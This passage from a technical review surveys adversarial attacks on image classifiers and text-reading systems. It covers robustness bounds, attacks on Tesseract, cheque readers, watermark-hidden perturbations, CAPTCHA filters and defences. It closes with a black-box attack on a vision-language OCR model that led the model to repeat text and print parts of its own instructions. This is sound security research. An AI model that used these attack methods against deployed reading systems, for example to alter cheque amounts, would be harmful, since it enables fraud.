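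### Limits estimated from real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated a limit on robustness from the images instead of assuming a distribution. If a classifier misreads some share α of the images, an attacker can cause more errors by moving other images into the part of the cube where those mistakes occur. The most robust classifier with that error rate would make its mistakes in the region that the fewest other images can reach within the attacker's budget. Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for such a region by drawing boxes around dense clusters of images and treating everything outside the boxes as error.

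They set α close to the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks on unaltered images, then compared the resulting limit with those networks' error under attack.

| | Estimated lowest error under attack | Error of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ budget 0.3 | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The digit network appeared to be near its limit, but the photograph network was nearly 24 percentage points from its own, so the geometry of the images could not account for all of its errors. The best CIFAR-10 networks have since reduced the error under attack to about 25 per cent. This is below the estimated limit of 29.21 per cent, but it does not contradict the estimate, because these networks also make fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

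*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reports that the estimates were also too high, because a better search could find a safer place for the mistakes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier that misreads 5 per cent of unaltered images, the new method lowered the estimated limit from 18.1 to 6.3 per cent. In every setting tested, the limit was close to the error rate without an attack, so this kind of geometry explains little of the fragility of existing networks. The estimates show where a classifier's mistakes could lie, but not how to train such a classifier. They also ignore how the images are labelled, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues is essential to understanding the limits.

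### How much training data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the available images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on almost all of its training images but only 47 per cent of the test images. On MNIST the gap was small. Ding and colleagues found the same contrast. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 90.3 per cent on training photographs and 43.2 per cent on test photographs, compared with 100 and 98.1 per cent for binarised digits.

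Schmidt and colleagues studied this problem in a simple model with two classes. Each image has d values, and each value is the class average for that position plus Gaussian noise. The average image of one class is the negative of the other's. To classify a new image, one can multiply each of its values by the corresponding value of a labelled example and add up the products. If the sum is positive, the new image is assigned to the example's class.

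Suppose the images have 784 values, the class averages are +1 or −1 at each position, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.2. One labelled example is enough to classify about 99 per cent of new images correctly. But the example's values, which serve as the classifier's weights, are mostly noise. An attacker who changes every value by 0.5 in the worst direction exploits this noise, and accuracy falls to about 20 per cent. Averaging ten labelled examples cancels much of the noise but preserves the difference between the classes, and accuracy under the same attack rises to about 99 per cent.

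In this model, a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where √d is 28 for a digit and 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With too few examples, the best estimate of the class average is close to zero at every position, so an attacker with a small budget can subtract it. The two classes then look the same to any classifier trained on those examples.

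Their second model uses binary images, in which every value is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but a classifier that only adds up weighted values again needs many more for robustness. If the classifier first applies a threshold that turns every positive value into +1 and every negative one into −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough under attack too. A threshold can't do this for the Gaussian images, because many of their values lie close to zero.

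Experiments on real images followed the same pattern. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the thresholds gave nearly the best robustness then known, even without adversarial training. The thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

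SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, helped to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of image. It has more than 600,000 training images, and as more of them were used, ordinary accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did. Robustness can therefore require much more data than ordinary accuracy, even when the task is only to read digits.

More recent results on photographs support the idea that data was a bottleneck. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, compared with the original 50,000, although the network was also much larger. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on digits stopped improving after about 27,000 training images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the whole training set.

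Even when pixels are binary, a network still needs data to learn to recognise new objects. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the network for binarised photographs had a robust accuracy of 99.9 per cent on its training images but only 79.7 per cent on test images. Its clean accuracy on test images was almost the same, 80.0 per cent, so the remaining problem was recognising new objects rather than resisting attacks.

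### Black-and-white images that survive many flips

The guarantees for binarised digits limit how much each pixel may change, so they do not cover an attacker who flips a few pixels completely. For this kind of attack, Balkanski and colleagues proved that some classifiers are very robust on some images. For images with d black or white pixels and m classes, there is a classifier for which every class contains at least one image that survives

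d/4 − √(2d × ln m) / 2

flips. With 784 pixels and ten classes, this is 196 − 30, or about 166 flips, more than a fifth of the image.

The proof constructs the classifier from random patterns:

1. Choose ten random black-and-white images as templates, one per class. Two random images differ in about half their pixels, or 392. Some choice of ten templates makes every pair differ in more than 332.
2. Assign each new image to the template that it matches at the most pixels.
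3. Start from one of the templates. Each flip can bring the image one pixel closer to another template and takes it one pixel further from its own. The attacker therefore has to make at least half of the 332 flips, or 166, before another template matches as well.

Balkanski and colleagues' own attack, SCAR, fooled a trained digit classifier with only a few pixel flips. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to a specially constructed classifier and the most robust image in each of its classes. Those images are random static rather than handwriting. A second theorem is about typical images and a classifier that decides whether an image has more white pixels than black. It guarantees that a random image of d pixels withstands at least √d/8 flips on average, or 3.5 for 784 pixels.

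Even in theory, most images can be much easier to attack than the hardest one. A version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound, for L0 distance, applies to ten equal classes spread evenly through the cube of 784-pixel grey images. Under this bound, changing 68 pixels is enough to fool any classifier on at least 94 per cent of the images.

Real digits are also much closer together than random templates. Tramèr and colleagues changed about 25 pixels in many digits to turn them into ones that people read differently. A classifier that agreed with people would have to change its answer too, so it could not be robust to 166 flips on those digits. Trained networks can be even more fragile, because they may rely heavily on a few pixels instead of comparing the whole image with a template. The theorem rules out an attack that works on every classifier and every image with only a few flips, but it does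 not guarantee that trained digit classifiers are robust.

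## Attacks on working text-reading systems

Most of the character attacks described so far start from an image of a single digit or letter, but software that reads an invoice or a street sign has to turn a whole line or page into text. It may also clean or binarise the image first, then check the result against a dictionary or a second text reader. Some of these steps help an attacker and others hinder one. Balkanski and colleagues could attack about half of the printed words they tested by flipping a single pixel, but their attacks on commercial cheque-reading software succeeded on only 17 per cent of cheques.

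### From one label to a string

Older text readers cut a line into characters and classify each one, while many newer ones process the whole line at once. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) attacked a whole-line version of Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader. This version has one convolutional layer followed by four recurrent layers, which carry information along the line, so how it reads each letter depends on the neighbouring letters. At each position along the line, the network assigns a probability to each of 110 characters and to a blank.

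A wide letter covers several positions, and nothing in the image marks where one letter ends and the next begins. Tesseract's network therefore uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that lets many sequences of symbols stand for the same string. The software merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so both "a, a, t" and "a, blank, t" become "at". The probability of a string t for an image x is the sum over all such sequences, called alignments:

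p(t | x) = sum over alignments a of p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × p_M(a_M).

Here M is the number of positions and pᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability of symbol aᵢ at position i. Suppose a very short line has three positions with these probabilities:

| Position | "a" | "t" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "at". The most likely, "a, blank, t", has a probability of 0.288, and all five add up to 0.798. An attacker can raise the logarithm of this total probability for a chosen string, just as attacks on classifiers raise the logarithm of the target class's confidence.

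A targeted attack on a string has to get the length and every character right. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2018) points out that the attacker may need to insert or delete characters as well as replace them. The study examined 100 attacked strings of MNIST digits for each kind of edit. To turn 24500 into 294500, for example, the attack first changed the edges of the digits near the insertion point, and usually only the alignment around that point moved. The added pattern soon resembled the new digit, then shrank until people could not recognise it.

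Long lines are easier to attack when any error counts as success. If a text reader gets each character right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a 20-character line perfectly only 82 per cent of the time. But a random error often produces a non-word, which a dictionary or a person can catch.

### Turning words into their opposites

Song and Shmatikov therefore chose target words that would still make sense. They rendered 120 pairs of English words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", in four fonts, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. Their white-box attack, which kept the L2 distance small, made Tesseract output the opposite word in 79 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the style, and in about 93 per cent on average.

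The average L2 distance was about 3.0. If Song and Shmatikov measured it on Tesseract's pixel scale of −1 to 1, this equals 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly less than the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed to turn one handwritten digit into another chosen at random. Changing a whole word would then have been no harder than changing a digit, though the task was easier because the replacement words were chosen to have similar spellings.

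The researchers also altered lines in images of emails. In one, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, which reversed the meaning of a statement about troop numbers. These examples do not establish a success rate, but words from the list appeared in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection.

Errors in a text-reading system's output can mislead any program that uses it. Song and Shmatikov took 250 film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes for which they had already found word changes that fooled a program judging whether a review was positive. They made images that people would read as the original reviews and Tesseract would read as the altered ones. The program's accuracy fell from 100 to 5 per cent on these reviews, and from 100 to 0 per cent on longer reviews from another site. The attack changed about 30 per cent of the words in the short reviews but only 1 to 2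 per cent in the longer ones. Because all the reviews were already known to have word changes that would fool the program, these results measure how reliably the images make Tesseract output the altered text, not how often the whole attack would work on a random review.

The attack had several limits that attacks on single characters do not have. An altered word lost its effect when pasted into another document, because the recurrent layers also respond to the surrounding words. Tesseract returned nothing for images with too much noise, and it rejected one word at an L2 distance of 2.34, which is less than the average successful change. Tesseract still read one altered image of "superiority" as "inferiority" after it was printed and scanned, but that change had an L2 distance of 14.3.

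The altered images also failed to fool other text readers. One was an older version of Tesseract, which cuts the line into characters first. Another was OCRopus, which binarises the image, and this removed almost the entire perturbation. Binarisation therefore protects text readers against small changes, as it does digit classifiers, at least when the attacker has not prepared for it.

### One pixel on a word, two readers on a cheque

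An attacker who flips pixels completely can get past binarisation. Balkanski and colleagues used SCAR, an attack that flips pixels along the edges of strokes. They tested it on black-and-white images of 100 four-letter words that a newer version of Tesseract had read correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract output a different word that was also in the English dictionary. Flipping a single pixel was enough for about half of the words.

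SCAR succeeded much less often on words than on single characters, where it almost always succeeded. Balkanski and colleagues suggest that the dictionary rule was responsible, because changing one letter of a word often produces a non-word. The Pointwise attack succeeded more often here. The choice of pixel to flip mattered a great deal, and for the word "idle", most flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct reading.

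They also attacked a network that read handwritten amounts of two to eight digits from a Uruguayan bank's cheques. SimBA, which picks pixels at random, succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time because it scattered its flips over several digits. The limit on flips depended on the average number of stroke pixels per character, so a longer string gave the attacker more pixels to choose from but did not allow more flips.

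Commercial cheque software contains two readers, one for the amount in numerals and one for the amount in words. It flags a cheque if the two amounts differ or if either reader has low confidence. If an attacker could make each reader output a wrong amount half the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong on only a quarter of cheques, and their wrong amounts would often differ. The two readers that Balkanski and colleagues attacked also reported only their most probable amounts, and on an unaltered cheque the correct amount might be the only one on both lists.

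One attack targeted two cheque readers, one for the amount in numerals and one for the amount in words, with software from suppliers to most of the major US banks. It made both readers output the same wrong amount on 19 of 111 cheques. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 24 per cent. In about three-quarters of the successes, both readers reported at least 50 per cent confidence in the wrong amount. These confident errors required flipping an average of about 12 pixels in the numerals and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. In one case, both readers read a cheque for $401 as $701 with at least 80 per cent confidence.

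Requiring agreement probably explains much of the gap between cheques and single digits, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The cheque readers were different programs from the single-digit readers, and the cost of each query limited the search. The 17 per cent figure also comes from testing one attack on 2020 software, so a better attack might do more damage.

### Hiding the change in a watermark

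Faint noise is easy to see on the white background of a printed page. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) hid it inside a grey watermark, which people are used to seeing on documents. They attacked Calamari-OCR, an open-source program with two convolutional layers and a recurrent one. Their test set had 1,092 images of words, 1,479 of sentences and 97 of paragraphs, all of which the program read correctly before the attack.

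With or without a watermark, their white-box attack always produced the chosen text, whether it changed one letter or a whole word. Without the watermark, changing a letter needed an average squared change more than twice as large and several times as many steps. This comparison leaves out the watermark itself, which adds visible ink to the page. The highest average they report for changing a letter that the watermark covers is 43.6, but covering 1 per cent of a white image with the grey they used would alone add a mean squared change of about 66.

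Plain watermarks, without any attack, also lowered accuracy to 6.6 per cent for words in Courier, a thin font, and to between 53 and 77 per cent for the other four fonts. The success rate of an untargeted attack with a watermark would therefore include errors that the watermark causes anyway. This matters less for a targeted attack, because a plain watermark seldom produces the word the attacker chose.

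Chen and colleagues also moved the watermark about 10 pixels to the right so it no longer covered the letter they wanted to change. The attack still succeeded on 36 to 45 per cent of words in four of the fonts and 83 per cent in Courier, though it needed much larger changes. A classifier that receives each letter separately could not make this kind of error. Deleting a letter was easier than replacing or inserting one, because a blurred letter can turn into a blank, which CTC removes.

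### Words on signs and objects in photographs

Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of white-box attack on a network that reads words in photographs of street scenes and on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which allows a rough comparison between strings and natural images. They tried to make the text reader output a common word of the same length and the classifier output a randomly chosen class.

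| Images | Success | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Words, ICDAR 2013 | 100% | 2.15 |
| Words, Street View Text | 100% | 1.26 |
| Words, IIIT 5K | 99.96% | 2.68 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 0.517 |

Almost every attack succeeded, so only the distances can show a difference between the networks. If both networks used the same pixel scale, the changes to the words had to be 2.4 to 5.2 times as large as the changes to the photographs. Carlini and Wagner's results for digits and ImageNet photographs differ in the same direction. But the comparison favours the text reader, because an attack on a word may have to change several characters, while an attack on a photograph only has to change one label. One attack turned "IMPORTED" into "BUSINESS", which has a different character at every position.

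### CAPTCHAs and filters

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from automated programs, often by asking the user to type distorted characters or select photographs. Some designers add adversarial perturbations to the images so that people can solve the puzzle but a neural network cannot. The website is then technically the attacker, and the network trying to solve the puzzle is the target. Because the automated program can filter the image before reading it, CAPTCHA research has tested filters more thoroughly than most other work on adversarial examples.

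Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017) worked with MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*. They used the fast gradient sign method to make a network misread a digit as an 8. Binarisation and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, each removed the noise from this image. They concluded that filters can remove the noise completely from black-and-white images. Most of their further experiments used photographs. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) describes how their method for photographs kept changing the image until it fooled the network even after a median filter.

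Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, measured the effect of filtering on text. They joined MNIST digits into strings of four, and a LeNet network read 95.87 per cent of these correctly. Four existing attacks reduced this to 0 per cent. They then tried binarisation alone and nine filters followed by binarisation:

| Attack | Binarised only | Best filter, then binarised |
|---|---|---|
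| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 83.30% | 94.15% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 73.51% | 78.28% |
| JSMA | 13.93% | 68.99% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 1.38% | 32.69% |

Binarisation undid most of the damage from small changes spread over many pixels but almost none of the damage from large changes to a few pixels. Tests on single digits had shown the same pattern. The percentages are for whole four-digit strings. If errors on the four digits were independent, an accuracy of 32.69 per cent would mean LeNet read about 76 per cent of individual digits correctly.

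Shi and colleagues explain that a program can discard colour and background because only the shape of a character matters. They considered designing the noise to survive this cleaning. Noise that survived filtering alone could leave the image legible, but noise that survived both filtering and binarisation made it unreadable to people too.

They got better results by altering the wave patterns that make up the whole image, which changed the shapes and edges of the digits. They accepted visible changes as long as the digits stayed readable. After every filter they tried, followed by binarisation, LeNet read at most 11.66 per cent of the strings, and none of their networks read more than 38.52 per cent. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) also reports that its text resisted filters. A Gaussian blur raised DenseNet169's score from 6.3 to 17.7 per cent, but the other five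 networks tested stayed below 11 per cent.

Filters helped even less on Shi and colleagues' photographs. GoogLeNet solved 51.69 per cent of the ordinary images, none of those attacked with its own gradients, and at most 3.9 per cent of the attacked images after filtering. Comparing this with the 94.15 per cent for text does not show that filters work far better on characters, because Shi and colleagues used attacks they had improved for the purpose and did not binarise the photographs. Their improved attacks on text are a closer match, and those also resisted cleaning.

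Faint noise is easier to remove from text than from natural images because text stays legible when binarised. Binarising does not help when the attacker changes the strokes themselves.

### Cleaning characters with a trained network

Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent defence, *TopoReformer*, which cleans images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. They train the network on unattacked images, with a penalty based on topology, the study of properties such as connections and loops that survive stretching. The penalty compares distances between the images in a training batch before and after compression, so it preserves how images group together but does not directly measure whether an 8 keeps its two loops.

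The defence works poorly on whole words, so Kumar and colleagues cut each word into characters, clean these separately and join them again. They tested it against Chen and colleagues' watermark attack on five text readers:

| Text reader | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.83% |
| Rosetta | 99.83% | 44.08% |
| STAR-Net | 98.92% | 65.17% |
| RARE | 99.92% | 87.67% |
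| TRBA | 99.83% | 60.75% |

The attack still succeeded more than half the time on four of the five. The defence also did badly on single characters when the attacker took it into account. An attack that computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the cleaning step succeeded on 81 per cent of MNIST digits and 84 per cent of EMNIST letters.

A version that also averaged the gradients over random transformations of the image succeeded less often, at 37 and 44 per cent. An attacker can choose the better of the two attacks, so the higher figures are the relevant ones, although Kumar and colleagues take the lower ones as a sign that the defence makes the network more stable. The tests with projected gradient descent provide little evidence about the defence, because the L∞ budget was at most 0.01, compared with the usual 0.3 for digits. The undefended digit network was still about 97 per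 cent precise at that budget.

### Reading systems that generate text

Some newer systems read a page with a vision-language model, which turns the image into a sequence of numerical tokens and then generates the text one piece at a time, as a chatbot does. These systems are not plain convolutional classifiers, and they can omit or repeat a paragraph, which a digit classifier cannot do.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked one such model, DeepSeek-OCR, in work published in August 2026. They used only the text it returned, without confidences or gradients. Their objective was the similarity between two strings,

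ρ = 2M / (length of the first + length of the second),

where M is the number of characters in matching blocks. "Increase" and "decrease" share the block "crease", so ρ is 12/16, or 0.75. The untargeted attack tries to lower the similarity to the original output, and the targeted attack tries to raise the similarity to a chosen text. If "increase" became "decrease" on a page of 4,000 characters, the similarity would still be 0.9995. The untargeted objective therefore rewards widespread damage far more than a small change that reverses the meaning.

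The attack estimates a gradient by changing all the pixels in random directions and measuring how the similarity changes. It makes at most 181 queries per page. In the pilot, the L∞ budget was 8/255, and an untargeted attack counted as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less. None of the nine English pages reached this threshold. In the targeted tests on Chinese pages, the output did not change.

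The more severe failures came from DeepSeek-OCR's official demonstration pages, which Sun and colleagues kept out of the pilot. These pages show how such a system can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does. On one page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated a passage and printed parts of its own instructions. The similarity fell to 0.0571, so even this page would have missed the threshold. In a targeted attack on another page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never contained the requested phrase.

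Nine failures do not show that the model is robust either. If the pages were a random sample, a true success rate of up to about 28 per cent would be compatible with the result. The search was also short. Even with access to the network's confidence scores, Alzantot and colleagues' evolutionary attack needed a median of 996 queries for a single MNIST digit. Sun and colleagues estimated each gradient from four random directions, although a page image can have millions of values. DeepSeek-OCR's weights are public, but they did not run a white-box attack for comparison, so it is unclear whether the model resisted the perturbations or the search failed to find effective ones.
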